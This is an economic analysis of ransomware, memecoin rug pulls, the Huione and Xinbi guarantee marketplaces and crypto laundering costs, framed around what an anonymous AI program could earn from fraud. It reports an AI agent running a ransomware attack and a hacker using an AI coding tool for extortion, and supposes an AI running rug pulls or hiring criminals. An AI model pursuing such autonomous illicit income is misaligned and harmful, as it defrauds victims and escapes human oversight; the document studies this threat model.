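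The average price of access to a victim's network fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to data in Chainalysis's report. Even free access would add little to ransomware gangs' profits, because the hackers who sell access received about $14 million in 2025, less than 2 per cent of what victims paid in ransoms. Cheaper access does make it easier to start a gang, and the number of groups listing victims rose from 91 to 117 between the second and third quarters of 2026. As in Herley and Florêncio's model of phishing, newcomers can reduce the average gang's income without raising the total.

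AI now also reduces the labour of an attack. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacker had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. According to The Japan Times (2025), the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. If 15 per cent of the victims paid in full, as in Coveware's later cases of data theft, the hacker would have received between about $190,000 and $1.3 million. That is a lot for one person, but even the higher figure is less than a tenth of ALPHV's $15 million a month.

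In late June 2026, an AI agent did most of the work in an attack that the security company Sysdig named JadePuffer and calls the first extortion campaign of this kind. The agent moved through the victim's systems, locked data and delivered the ransom note, though CyberScoop notes that it did not carry out every step. The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026) reports that the agent diagnosed a failed login in 31 seconds but never saved the decryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the data by paying. If such mistakes become common, future victims of AI-run attacks will have even less reason to pay.

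AI can also help a small gang compete with large ones. Check Point says leaked chats show that about nine people ran The Gentlemen, one of the three largest ransomware operations, using tools built with AI's help. They also relied on a wider network of affiliates, and may have taken some of their business from other gangs.

How much extra attacks add to ransomware gangs' total income depends on how many of the extra victims pay. If gangs had attacked another 8,000 organisations in 2025, and those victims had paid as often and as much on average as the rest, income would have doubled. If only 2.5 per cent of the extra victims had paid, as in the MOVEit campaign, income would have risen by about 9 per cent, assuming the same average payment.

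AI might raise income more by making threats more effective. Arete told Chainalysis that some gangs now analyse stolen data to tell victims exactly what publication would reveal. A language model could do this cheaply for thousands of documents. Sensitive data can still bring very large ransoms. A few payments by law firms helped to push the average ransom payment recorded by Coveware to $1.88 million in a quarter when the share of victims who paid fell to a record low.

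## Crypto token fraud: fast income that depends on attention

Unlike a ransomware gang, which has to negotiate with its victims, the creator of a fraudulent crypto token never has to speak to them. Strangers find the token on a public market and buy it from a program. No bank can recall their payments, and the scheme may be over within an hour. It needs no workers, premises or bank accounts, so it is probably the kind of fraud an AI could most easily run alone.

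Most such tokens are memecoins, which do nothing and have value only while they are popular. Creators cheat buyers in two main ways. In a rug pull, they withdraw the money behind the token. In a pump-and-dump, insiders push up the price, often by trading with each other, and then sell their own tokens to latecomers. Researchers often count both as rug pulls.

### Which conduct is illegal

A token creator who promises to build something but plans from the start to take the money commits fraud in almost any country. So does one who secretly prevents buyers from reselling. The law is less clear about a creator who promises nothing, launches a token that is obviously a joke, and sells early at a profit.

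American courts have also considered what the platforms owe buyers. DLA Piper's *Meme coins alleged to be securities in two new class actions* (2025) describes two suits against pump.fun, the main site for launching memecoins on the Solana blockchain. The buyers argue that memecoins are securities, which sellers would normally have to register. In March 2026 a New York judge dismissed a suit against the creator of an exchange on which unidentified people had sold scam tokens, according to Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims*.

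### The arithmetic of a trading pool

Many of these tokens trade against a pool, a program that holds some of the token and some of an established currency. The pool sets its price by keeping the product of the two holdings fixed. Suppose a creator puts in 1,000,000 tokens and 10 units of currency, and buyers then add 30 units:

1,000,000 × 10 = 250,000 × 40 = 10,000,000

The pool now holds 40 units, so it can keep only 250,000 tokens, and the buyers receive the other 750,000. The price has risen 16-fold, from 0.00001 to 0.00016 units per token. If the creator withdraws the pool, they get 40 units, including the 10 they put in, so they gain at most the 30 units that buyers put in, before fees.

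At the last price, the million tokens have a market value of 160 units, more than five times what buyers paid in. So the market values in news stories about memecoins are a poor guide to how much money anyone could take.

Raising the price is also much easier than making money from it. In the example, buying about 4 units at the start would double the price. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (Mongardini and Mei, 2025) identified 72 cases in which a few traders inflated a memecoin's price this way. The median outlay was $54, and in half of the cases the price rose by more than 500 per cent. To profit, the manipulators still needed other people to buy at the new price.

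Some platforms prevent creators from withdrawing the pool. In early 2025, when a pump.fun token reached a market value of about $100,000, the platform moved it to an ordinary exchange with about $17,000 of liquidity and destroyed the rights to withdraw that liquidity, according to The Block's *Pump.fun sees rapid decline in graduating tokens as memecoin frenzy fizzles out*. Creators can still buy early and sell to later buyers, but a sale can't bring in more currency than the pool holds.

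### Millions of launches, and loose labels for fraud

Creators launched 18.67 million tokens on pump.fun between January 2024 and June 2026. Crawford (2026), in *Pump.fun Memecoins See 68% Die on Launch Day, Study Finds*, reports that 69 per cent of them last traded on the day they appeared and another 12 per cent the next day. Gafarov (2026), in *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad*, recorded 200,443 launches in 88 hours in September 2026, or about 54,000 a day.

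The share of tokens that counts as fraud depends heavily on the definition. *From Hype to Collapse* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 100,063 tokens that reached three Solana exchanges in the first half of 2025 and labelled 76 per cent of them rug pulls. The researchers checked a random sample of 382 by hand and found one error. *Catching the Rug* (Li, Nott-Whaley and colleagues, 2026) labelled 61 per cent of the pump.fun tokens in its test data as rug pulls. Its definition includes any token that goes untraded for more than 80 per cent of its lifetime, so a token made as a harmless joke that nobody bought can count as a rug pull.

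Mongardini and Mei examined 707 memecoins that more than doubled in price over three months. Of these, 83 per cent showed signs of manipulation or conditions that make manipulation easy, such as a few owners holding most of the tokens. But only two later ended in an apparent rug pull, and 60 went through a pump-and-dump. Gafarov avoids calling any group of traders manipulative, because a blockchain's record of trades does not show what the traders intended.

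### Ordinary takings and famous ones

The table compares ordinary cases with famous ones. The Ethereum examples come from *Serial Scammers and Attack of the Clones* (2024) and *Trade or Trick?* (2021). The figure for creators who secretly buy their own tokens comes from Pine Analytics' *Exit Liquidity Machines*, as reported by MyToken. The LIBRA figure is an allegation described by Cahill (2025), a law firm on the defence side.

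| Case | Amount |
|---|---|
| Median pump.fun launch, September 2026 | The pool never held more than 1 SOL |
| A typical small rug pull on Ethereum | 0.19 ETH (5 put in, 5.19 taken out) |
| Creators secretly buying their own tokens at launch | About 1 SOL per launch on average |
| Solana rug pulls in the first half of 2025 | About $2,000 lost per token on average |
| One rug pull on the exchange Uniswap | About $43,000 in 30 minutes |
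| Largest rug pull in a study of the exchange Raydium | $1.9 million |
| LIBRA, February 2025 | Over $280 million, allegedly |

SOL is Solana's own currency, and one SOL cost roughly $100 to $300 in 2025. There seems to be no published median for what fraudsters gain. In Gafarov's data, the pool never held more than 1 SOL in 53 per cent of launches with complete records, honest ones included, so nobody could have taken out more than a few hundred dollars at once from those launches.

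The $2,000 average comes from dividing the $151 million in losses that Chen and colleagues measured by the 76,469 rug pulls they found. Since they counted only tokens that had reached an exchange, the average for all fraudulent launches is probably lower. The money went to 7,322 addresses, an average of about $21,000 each over six months, though one person can control many addresses.

### The LIBRA token

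Hayden Davis launched the crypto token LIBRA on 14 February 2025 and marketed it as a way to raise money for small businesses in Argentina. The country's president, Javier Milei, briefly endorsed it on social media. The token's market value rose to several billion dollars and collapsed within hours.

Buyers suing in New York allege that Davis took more than $280 million they had paid into the pool. No court has confirmed this figure. If it is right, buyers as a group lost at least that much, because the pool had no other source of money. Other early traders may have profited too, which would make the losses larger. The $280 million is more than the $151 million total that Chen and colleagues measured, although their data covers the same months and the exchange where LIBRA launched, so they must have left LIBRA out or counted only part of its losses.

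The public record of payments helped investigators. In July 2026, an Argentine judge ordered several accounts frozen and sought the owners of 25 wallets, according to *$Libra* (El Día, 2026). In August, *$LIBRA* (González del Solar, 2026) reported that Davis had transferred millions of dollars before the launch and that the money ended up with an informal money changer near Buenos Aires.

So far, though, the courts have not made anyone give up the money. In August 2025 the New York court refused to freeze the defendants' assets. El Destape's *Estafa $LIBRA* (2026) reported on 1 October 2026 that an American court had closed a case against Davis. Later that month the American government turned down Argentina's request for help. *El gobierno de EE.UU. no ve que en el caso $LIBRA haya* (Alconada Mon, 2026) reports that the government saw no evidence of a crime and argued that a politician who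 promotes a speculative asset is not luring buyers into a trap.

The Rio Times' *Argentina Clears Milei and 10 in LIBRA Case* (2026) reports that on 23 October the Argentine judge found no crime and dismissed the case against Milei, his sister and nine others. Perfil's *Causa $LIBRA* (2026) criticizes the judge for doing so without formally questioning any suspect, even though the file contained deleted chats and notes about payments. On 1 December the judge refused an anti-corruption office's request to reopen the case and rejected appeals from investors and civil groups, according to M24Digital's *Caso $LIBRA* (2026).

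### Competing for attention

LIBRA had a president's endorsement, but most tokens compete for attention with tens of thousands of others launched the same day. Chen and colleagues found that fraudsters pay influencers, take over influencers' accounts or imitate well-known tokens. An AI could do some of this, but it would have to outbid or outwit other fraudsters doing the same.

An AI can sometimes attract attention just by being an AI. Fortune (2024) describes Fartcoin, a memecoin that a chatbot thought up and an unidentified person launched. Another AI-themed memecoin, Goatseus Maximus, reached a market value of $1.3 billion in November 2024 and was down to $510 million a month later. Neither figure measures what the creators earned. Such tokens also benefited from novelty, which will wear off as AI-made tokens become common.

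### Rival programs

Automated traders called sniper bots buy new tokens within seconds and sell them to later buyers. Their gains come from the same pool as the creator's. Suppose that in the earlier example a bot first buys 5 units' worth of tokens and other buyers then add their 30. The bot sells all its tokens for 27 units, a gain of 22. That leaves 18 in the pool, so the creator gains only 8. If the creator withdraws the pool before the bot sells, the creator gains 35 and the bot loses its 5. The creator and the bot therefore each have a reason to cash out quickly, before many ordinary buyers have arrived.

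Pine Analytics found that more than half of pump.fun tokens had at least one purchase, by a bot or another trader, in the same block as the launch, meaning almost instantly. Some creators secretly fund the wallets that make these purchases. In the 88 hours Gafarov studied, there were about 100,000 cases in which one funder supplied at least three wallets that then bought the same token.

A newcomer can't easily profit by copying these groups. Gafarov simulated a trader who bought as soon as a known group appeared, and the trader lost money under all 32 combinations of delays, costs and selling rules. An AI might do better with faster connections or by launching its own tokens, but its rivals in this market are already programs.

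### Falling demand

Memecoins had a total market value of $30 billion to $38 billion in June 2026, down from a peak of $150 billion in 2024. The Block's *Pump.fun activity craters 80% in three months, dragging Solana fees lower* (2026) reports that pump.fun's revenue averaged $800,000 a day that month, compared with $4.8 million six months earlier. Only 0.26 per cent of its tokens attracted enough money to move to an ordinary exchange.

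Repeated frauds may have driven buyers away, but they are not the only explanation. The market had lost $47 billion in value by early February 2025, before LIBRA launched, according to The Defiant. Traders have also moved to other kinds of speculation. *Pump.fun Graduation Regime Windows* (Kamat, 2026), a study of 832,941 tokens, attributes much of the fall in the success rate to a growing share of launches whose creators buy none of their own tokens.

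The market may have partly recovered since June. Gafarov counted 5,862 tokens moving to an exchange in September, or 2.9 for every 100 launched, about 11 times the June rate. The June rate comes from a different source, which may measure this differently, and some of the tokens Gafarov counted were probably launched before his study began.

### What an anonymous program could take

Token fraud is good evidence that a program could earn money without revealing who runs it. Creating a token on Solana costs less than $20, and the creators of many scam tokens remain unidentified. A program that carried out ten rug pulls at the $2,000 average would take $20,000 a week, enough to rent a lot of computing power. It would also need currency to put into its pools, and would lose some of it whenever a bot sold its tokens before the program withdrew the money.

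The whole trade brings in much less money than you would expect from the number of launches. The $151 million that Chen and colleagues measured comes to about $25 million a month. A program that captured a tenth of that would make about $2.5 million a month, roughly as much as a scam company with 300 workers. It would have to run more than 1,200 rug pulls of average size each month, and many of the buyers would come from other fraudsters' tokens.

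Launching far more tokens would not raise income in proportion. The creators in Pine Analytics' data made about 15,000 SOL in 30 days from just over 15,000 launches, or about one SOL per launch. If a program added another 15,000 launches and buyers spent no more in total, the average would fall to about half a SOL.

If the allegations about LIBRA are right, a token fraud can make hundreds of millions of dollars in a day. But LIBRA depended on a head of state's endorsement and involved named people who dealt with each other before the launch. An anonymous program would have to win or steal an endorsement of similar value, and people who buy one celebrity-endorsed token that collapses may not buy another.

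## Huione Guarantee and the markets that supply fraud

The creator of a crypto token can run a fraud alone, but most other fraudsters buy some of the tools, data or labour they need from specialist criminals. Researchers call this trade crime-as-a-service. An AI or any other newcomer with enough money could in principle buy what established gangs took years to build.

Huione Guarantee was the largest known market for such services. It opened in 2021, operated through Chinese-language groups on the messaging app Telegram and belonged to Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. It handled at least $31 billion in transactions over its lifetime, according to *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a commentary for the British think tank RUSI by Tom Robinson, co-founder of the blockchain analysis company Elliptic. By comparison, Silk Road, a famous online drug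 market, handled $216 million.

### What the vendors sold

A scam operator needs people to target, a way to reach and deceive them, and a way to move their money. Huione's vendors sold stolen personal data, SIM cards, social media accounts, fake investment websites and laundering services. Some markets of this kind also sell tasers and electrified shackles, which scam compounds use to control trafficked workers.

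Some of these products are cheap because one seller can supply many gangs. If a developer spends $10,000 building a fake trading site, 50 sales at $200 cover the cost. Laundering does not get cheaper in the same way, because each job takes up the launderer's time and bank accounts.

### Deposits and held payments

Criminals can't sue each other, so a buyer who pays first may receive nothing, and a seller who delivers first may go unpaid. Flare's *The Prehistory of Chinese-Language Guarantee Marketplaces* explains that a guarantee marketplace deals with this by having the buyer pay the operator, which passes the money to the seller only after the buyer confirms delivery. The operator also settles disputes. In return, it collects transaction fees, advertising fees and deposits from vendors.

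The operator can use a vendor's deposit to compensate cheated customers. Recorded Future's *Evolution of Chinese-Language Guarantee Telegram Marketplaces* examined Dabai Guarantee, a rival to Huione that probably opened in December 2024. Of 19 trading groups it lists, 14 had deposits of 500 USDT (Tether's dollar stablecoin), and the largest deposit was 2,888 USDT. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) found deposits of $500 to $1,500 on a forum where criminals sell software that hides malware from antivirus programs.

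Deposits this small cannot cover a large trade. One Dabai group recruited teams to buy goods in Japanese and South Korean shops, probably with stolen card details. Its organiser had deposited 1,000 USDT but paid one team 10,629 USDT. The team's main protection was that Dabai handled the payment and released it when the job was done.

### Why $24 billion in volume was not revenue

In January 2025 Elliptic estimated that Huione Guarantee and its vendors had received at least $24 billion in cryptocurrency, according to The Hacker News' *HuiOne Telegram Market* (2025). ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Elliptic had linked thousands of wallets to Huione's businesses and vendors. The estimate is therefore based on actual payments, which makes it more reliable than a count of advertisements. *A Bulletproof Business* (2026) analysed 1.1 million messages from 167 criminal Telegram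 communities and found that a single group accounted for over half of the advertisements for technical infrastructure.

Elliptic's total was $27 billion when the market closed in May 2025, according to The Block's *World's largest illicit online marketplace Haowang shuts down after Telegram intervention*. The total later rose to $31 billion, probably because Elliptic had found more wallets.

The market and its vendors earned far less than these totals. Suppose a scam company sends $1 million in stolen money to a launderer, who returns $750,000. If the market charges the launderer 1 per cent of the $1 million, the market earns $10,000 and the launderer earns $240,000 before other costs. The recorded volume is $1 million, or $1.75 million if analysts also count the returned money. At this hypothetical 1 per cent fee, the market would have earned $240 million on $24 billion in volume over about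 four years.

Real data shows a similar gap. crypto.news' *Xinbi emerges as a $17.9b hub for illicit crypto flows* reports that TRM Labs traced $17.9 billion in total volume through a rival market, Xinbi Guarantee, but only $8.9 billion in inflows. Nearly $6 billion of Huione's $24 billion went through a Telegram bot used mainly for online gambling, although some of the bets may have been money laundering.

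Elliptic also traced at least $103 billion to Huione Pay, the group's payment business. Adding this to the marketplace's volume could count the same money twice, because the marketplace relied on Huione Pay. According to AML Intelligence (2025), American officials alleged that the whole group laundered at least $4 billion in illicit funds between August 2021 and January 2025. Their figure covers only money they considered criminal, whereas Elliptic counted everything the wallets received.

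### The closure of Huione and the rise of Xinbi

In May 2025 FinCEN proposed cutting Huione Group off from the American financial system. Telegram soon banned thousands of Huione Guarantee's channels, and the marketplace announced that it was closing. FinCEN finalized the rule in October. American banks must now check that foreign banks are not using accounts with them to move Huione's money.

Losing Telegram did the immediate damage to the marketplace, since customers paid in USDT and the marketplace closed five months before the final rule. Losing banking access probably mattered more to the group's payment business. In June 2026 the U.S. Treasury proposed extending the rule to H-Pay Service and any successor, according to *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans*.

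Huione encouraged its vendors to move to Tudou Guarantee, in which it owned a large stake. Tudou closed in January 2026 under pressure from the Chinese police. According to Flare's *The Tudou Succession*, three rival markets each announced that they had acquired Tudou, but much of its trade went to Xinbi.

Telegram had also banned Xinbi's channels in May 2025, but Xinbi opened new ones. Telegram then said it would no longer prohibit guarantee markets, because they gave Chinese users a way around controls on moving money abroad. By 2026 Xinbi had more than half a million users and handled $35 million a day.

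The United States imposed sanctions on Xinbi on 9 September 2026 and, with Tether's help, seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets, according to *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026). That equals about a day and a half of Xinbi's trade. The loss of its channels was probably more serious. *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (TRM Labs, 2026) reports that a court had authorised their seizure and that Telegram banned the market.

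Xinbi had prepared for the seizure. It had been moving vendors to a separate messaging app since about June 2025 and had launched its own digital wallet, according to U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* (2026). Afterward, it told users it would switch to a stablecoin that is harder to freeze. Robinson told Reddick that Xinbi would probably try to relaunch but would find it very difficult.

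| Market | Estimated lifetime volume | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Huione Guarantee | At least $31 billion | Closed in May 2025 |
| Tudou Guarantee | $12 billion to $14.6 billion | Closed in January 2026 |
| Xinbi Guarantee | Over $24 billion | Lost its main Telegram channels in September 2026 |

Closing Tudou seems to have reduced trade on the largest markets. Schneier on Security's *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market* (2026) quotes a report that Tudou and Xinbi together handled close to $2 billion a month. After Tudou closed, Xinbi handled $35 million a day, or about $1.1 billion a month. Smaller markets may have taken over some of the lost trade.

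### What a newcomer could buy

An entrant with money but no staff, contacts or reputation could get much of what it lacks from such a market. Vendors supply the staff, and Dabai's employees partly replace contacts by introducing buyers to sellers and criminal groups to possible partners. A payment held in escrow lets a stranger trade without a reputation, because the seller knows the money is there.

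The market can also supply people for work that software cannot do. The teams shopping in Japan and South Korea didn't have to deal directly with the organiser, who was probably in another country. An AI able to write Chinese and pay in USDT could in principle hire them in the same way. However, Huione and Xinbi did vet their merchants, according to Lawfare, an American publication on security and law.

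At the prices scam companies pay, a newcomer could buy a copy of a fake trading site and the documents for ten social media profiles for around $1,200. But Xinbi had more than 4,600 vendors in September 2026, and rival gangs and other newcomers can buy the same basic tools at the same prices. They all compete for the same victims.

### Why sellers cheat strangers

Herley and Florêncio, in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), argue that open criminal markets serve newcomers badly. At the time, criminals traded stolen card numbers in chat channels, sometimes for 50 cents when the account held $2,000. Nobody who could easily withdraw the $2,000 would sell at that price, so Herley and Florêncio conclude that the sellers were either cheats or could not turn the numbers into cash.

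Their reasoning draws on the economist George Akerlof's model of used-car sales, in which only the seller knows whether a car is defective. Let an item's quality, q, be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its owner will sell for any price above q, and a buyer who knew the quality would pay up to 1.5q. At a price p, only owners of items with quality below p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer who cannot judge quality will therefore pay at most

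1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

This is less than p, so nobody trades, even though every item is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Sellers who take the money and deliver nothing raise buyers' costs. If half of all sellers do this, a buyer spends an average of $200 to get a $100 item. Herley and Florêncio call the extra cost a tax on every trade. Gangs avoid it by dealing repeatedly with partners they trust, which leaves newcomers and cheats to trade with each other in the open market.

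A trade can still be worthwhile if the buyer can make much better use of an item than its owner can. In the model, trade becomes possible if items are worth at least twice as much to buyers as to their owners, or four times as much if half of the sellers deliver nothing. Lists of people whom human scammers had dropped as not worth their time might meet that threshold for an AI that could hold conversations for a few cents.

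### How far a guarantee solves the problem

Later research shows that criminals can make anonymous markets work. In *Then and Now*, Allodi, Corradin and Massacci compared the leaked records of a failed German-language forum with a busy Russian-language one. The German forum had ranks and reputation scores, but its administrators failed to enforce the rules, and members could not tell cheats from honest traders. Trade flourished on the Russian forum, where the rules were enforced.

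Guarantee marketplaces also hold the buyer's payment. If the operator charges a 1 per cent fee and returns the money when nothing arrives, an item priced at $100 costs $101 instead of $200. The billions of dollars that passed through Huione are strong evidence against applying the 2009 argument to these markets, at least for services whose delivery is easy to check. But the volume does not show how much of the trade was between strangers rather than regular partners.

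A guarantee is weaker when the buyer cannot easily check quality. An arbitrator can see whether a website works, but not whether the seller of a list of likely victims has sold it to 20 other gangs. Herley and Florêncio describe phishing kits with hidden code that also sent the stolen passwords to the kit's author. A buyer might confirm delivery long before noticing either problem.

Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group's Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026) shows that even a large trader can struggle. Tajin Group, a fraud and laundering gang, claimed to have a deposit of 208,848 USDT with Xinbi, about 70 times the largest deposit in the Dabai list. It still complained of intense competition and of payment card suppliers it could not trust, and it was constantly looking for partners with access to payment systems.

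Suppliers take a larger share of the profit when buyers can't easily replace them. Hackers who sell access to company networks get a tiny fraction of what ransomware gangs take in. A supplier of something scarcer, such as an account that can receive millions of dollars without alarming a bank, can demand a much larger share. Suppliers can also keep their best opportunities for themselves or for partners they know.

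### Police surveillance and dishonest operators

If newcomers can easily find a market, so can the police. Herley and Florêncio point out that investigators can pose as customers and follow the money. In 2017 the Dutch police secretly ran Hansa, an online drug market, for about a month. Recorded Future says Huione's ordinary website made it easier to track, which is probably why Dabai operates only on Telegram. In June 2026 the FBI seized a cloud computing account that Huione's subsidiaries had used.

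Traders also have to trust the operator, who could disappear with their money. Two of the wallets seized from Xinbi held $12 million and had collected payments from vendors. At a hypothetical fee of 1 per cent on $35 million a day, an operator would earn $350,000 a day, so $12 million would equal about 34 days of fees. Like the developers of ALPHV, an operator who expected the police to close the business within a month would make more by stealing the money.

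Seizures make this danger worse because even an honest operator may be unable to return the money. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Elliptic's view that the risk of a freeze undermines the mechanism these markets depend on. Vendors can't easily spread the risk because the markets generally let them use only one market at a time. Tajin left Dabai for Xinbi around May 2026, about four months before the American seizure.

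## From stolen funds to money that can be spent

Sending $1 million in stolen cryptocurrency can cost as little as $5 in fees, but exchanging it for dollars may cost $100,000 or more. The best evidence on the cost of moving the money comes from a study of romance-baiting payments by Griffin and Mei, two finance researchers at the University of Texas at Austin.

### How Griffin and Mei followed the money

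Griffin and Mei collected cryptocurrency addresses to which scammers had told victims to send money. The addresses came from victims, scam-reporting websites and USIP. After removing unused addresses and those that seemed to belong to exchanges or other services, they had 9,899 left. The study concentrates on Ethereum because the 4,512 addresses on that blockchain had received $8.3 billion, about 70 per cent of the money.

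Software then followed the money from address to address for up to five steps. It stopped at any exchange or other known service, and at any address with more than 2,000 transactions, because an address that busy probably didn't belong to one person.

Many trails ended at deposit addresses on exchanges. Each address belongs to one customer, whose identity the exchange is supposed to have checked. Griffin and Mei assumed that a deposit address that received more than $100,000 probably belonged to a scammer. Most of the others received less than $10,000, often in round sums, which is consistent with scammers paying victims fake profits to win their trust.

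The researchers built up their total in three steps.

1. The first round of tracing followed about $4 billion into the scammers' likely accounts.
2. Further tracing found more such accounts. Counting everything these accounts had received, from any source, gave $31.3 billion.
3. If one address had sent large sums to two deposit addresses, the researchers assumed that both belonged to the same customer. Adding these linked accounts brought the total to $94.6 billion between January 2020 and December 2024.

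The average for 2021 to 2023 was $27.8 billion a year. Stricter and looser tracing rules gave between $16.9 billion and $33.8 billion.

The total could be too high because it counts money twice if a scammer moves it from one exchange to another, and the accounts may also have received money from other crimes or from lawful business. It could be too low because most victims never report an address, and the total leaves out the Tron blockchain, which is popular in Southeast Asia. Griffin and Mei think the total is more likely too low. But the $4 billion they followed in the first round is only about 4 per cent of the total, so the rest depends heavily on their assumptions about who owned the accounts.

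A more reliable minimum is the roughly $5.6 billion a year that entered the scammers' network in payments of less than $500,000 from five exchanges that Americans and Europeans commonly used. Few large payments went back to those exchanges, so this figure should contain little double counting.

### Why the 2024 draft gave different figures

In February 2024, an earlier draft by Griffin and Mei put the total at $75.3 billion and transaction costs at 0.87 per cent.

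| | February 2024 draft | Latest draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum addresses at the start | 3,256 | 4,512 |
| End of the period (both start in January 2020) | February 2024 | December 2024 |
| Money entering suspicious accounts | $75.3 billion | $94.6 billion |
| Transaction costs | About $14 million | $13.1 million |
| Money traced into large accounts | $1.6 billion | $4 billion |
| Costs as a share of that money | 0.87% | 0.33% |

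The $75.3 billion covers about four years, so it can't be compared with the yearly average of $27.8 billion. Over their full periods, both drafts average $18 billion to $19 billion a year. The latest average is higher for 2021 to 2023 because most of the money arrived in those years and researchers had identified few of the addresses scammers used in 2024.

The figure fell from 0.87 to 0.33 per cent between the drafts mainly because the researchers traced two and a half times as much money into large accounts. Costs barely changed, and dividing the old cost of $14 million by the new total of $4 billion gives 0.35 per cent. The fall therefore does not show that scammers found cheaper ways to move money.

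Tether, whose stablecoin USDT made up most of the volume in the network, objected to the 2024 draft. Its chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, called the report "false and misleading" and said that "every asset can be seized" (Faux 2024, *'Pig-butchering' crypto scams have tricked investors out of more than $75 billion*). His claim about seizure does not contradict the finding that scammers preferred USDT. Faux notes that scammers have often cashed out by the time anyone reports the crime.

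Chainalysis objected more specifically that an address that receives some money from a scam may also receive money from other sources. This objection applies to the second and third steps of the calculation. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Tether is a customer of Chainalysis and Griffin owns a firm that traces and recovers stolen funds.

### What the 0.33 per cent leaves out

The $13.1 million in transaction costs consists of $9.9 million in fees for recording transactions on the blockchain and $3.2 million lost when swapping one cryptocurrency for another. It does not include payments to professional launderers, money lost to seizures, or the cost of converting cryptocurrency into dollars. Scammers probably spent more than $13.1 million on the small payments they sent to victims. The accounts that received less than $10,000 each took in $102 million in total, almost eight times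 the transaction costs, although some victims will have sent the money back.

Griffin and Mei compare the 0.33 per cent with older prices for laundering cash. Carrying euro notes from Europe to Colombia cost 7 to 16 per cent of their value. The US Treasury put launderers' commissions at 4 to 12 per cent in 2002 and 10 to 20 per cent in 2007. Griffin and Mei conclude that cryptocurrency is a cheaper way to move criminal money across borders.

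That is true of the transfer itself, but a launderer's commission also pays for someone to put their name on a bank account, explain the money to the bank and risk arrest. A blockchain cannot replace that person. A scammer whose USDT has reached an exchange still needs the exchange to release the money and a bank to accept it.

### What launderers charge

A New York Times investigation, republished by the NZ Herald in 2025, gives the clearest price for laundering. The reporters obtained internal documents from Huione and spoke to about half a dozen scammers and launderers. When the victim is American, the broker who arranges the laundering typically takes 15 per cent and pays the money mules out of that. If a victim sends $40,000 to a mule's bank account, the scammer receives $34,000, usually in USDT.

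The price of laundering also depends on the crime. Money stolen by posing as a government official costs more to launder, because the victims are more likely to call the police or their bank. Amerhauser and Thill likewise found that fees vary with the amount, the countries involved and the risk.

Chainalysis, in a January 2026 account republished by Asia Times, describes dealers who openly sell cryptocurrency from hacks and scams, sometimes at 10 to 20 per cent below the standard rate. The discount compensates buyers for the risk of prosecution or seizure. The thief loses at least the amount of the discount, because the dealer also needs a margin.

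| Service | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Moving cryptocurrency to an exchange account | 0.33% | Griffin and Mei |
| Selling cryptocurrency known to be stolen | 10% to 20%, sometimes | Chainalysis, in Asia Times |
| Turning an American victim's bank payment into USDT | About 15% | NZ Herald |
| Laundering money in China | Up to 60% | NZ Herald |

The Chinese price is the best evidence that enforcement can make laundering expensive. Since 2020 the Chinese authorities have arrested thousands of people and frozen large sums in a campaign against the sale of bank accounts. *Moving Bricks* (Chen, 2024), an anthropologist's study of laundering brokers in Cambodia, explains that launderers in China responded by withdrawing and redepositing cash, which sometimes meant flying people to other cities.

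A scammer who pays 60 per cent to launder money stolen from Chinese victims keeps $40 of every $100, compared with $85 at the 15 per cent rate for American victims' money. Stealing from Chinese victims is therefore less than half as profitable, even if they are just as easy to deceive. This may help explain why scammers turned to Western victims. Griffin and Mei found that the money came increasingly from Western exchanges after China banned cryptocurrency trading in September 2021, though the ban would also have reduced payments from Chinese victims.

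### How much the Chinese-language networks handle

Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of this, or about 20 per cent. They laundered over 10 per cent of the money stolen in romance-baiting scams. The networks grew partly because wealthy people in China wanted to move more money abroad than the government allows. Launderers can match these people with criminals who need to dispose of foreign money.

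The $16.1 billion covers only services that Chainalysis has identified and leaves out the guarantee marketplaces where many of them advertise. But it may count some money twice, because the services send money to each other.

TRM Labs gives a much higher figure for Chinese networks, over $100 billion, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets*. This is more than Chainalysis's total for all laundering, so the two firms must be counting different things. TRM may include the marketplaces.

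A 15 per cent fee on $16.1 billion would earn launderers about $2.4 billion, much of which would go to mules and other helpers.

Services that rely on people grow more slowly than automated ones. Dealers in stolen cryptocurrency took 236 days to handle their first $1 billion, while money-mule networks took 1,277 days. The slow part of laundering is finding people with bank accounts who will take the risk. In late 2025 the dealers processed their largest transactions in an average of 1.6 minutes, so an AI could save little time there.

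### Freezes and seizures

Tether can freeze USDT at any address. It froze more than $2.24 billion at 4,858 addresses in the 12 months to mid-2026, according to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal. Owners rarely get the money back. Tether has removed only 3.6 per cent of addresses from its blacklist, and in 2025 it destroyed more than half of the USDT it had frozen.

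The $2.24 billion in frozen money is about 2.7 per cent of the $82 billion that Chainalysis says criminals laundered in 2025. This is a rough estimate of the share criminals lose to freezes, because the two figures cover different periods, some of the frozen money did not come from fraud, and the true amount laundered may be much larger. Still, the share is far lower than Ardoino's claim that every asset can be seized would suggest. Tether can freeze any USDT, but it usually does so only after the authorities identify an address.

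Tether froze about 2.3 per cent of its USDT supply over three years, according to *Tether Freezes US$4.2B in USDT as Crime Crackdown Grows* (Islam, 2026). This commonly quoted share does not measure a criminal's risk of having funds frozen, because most USDT has nothing to do with crime.

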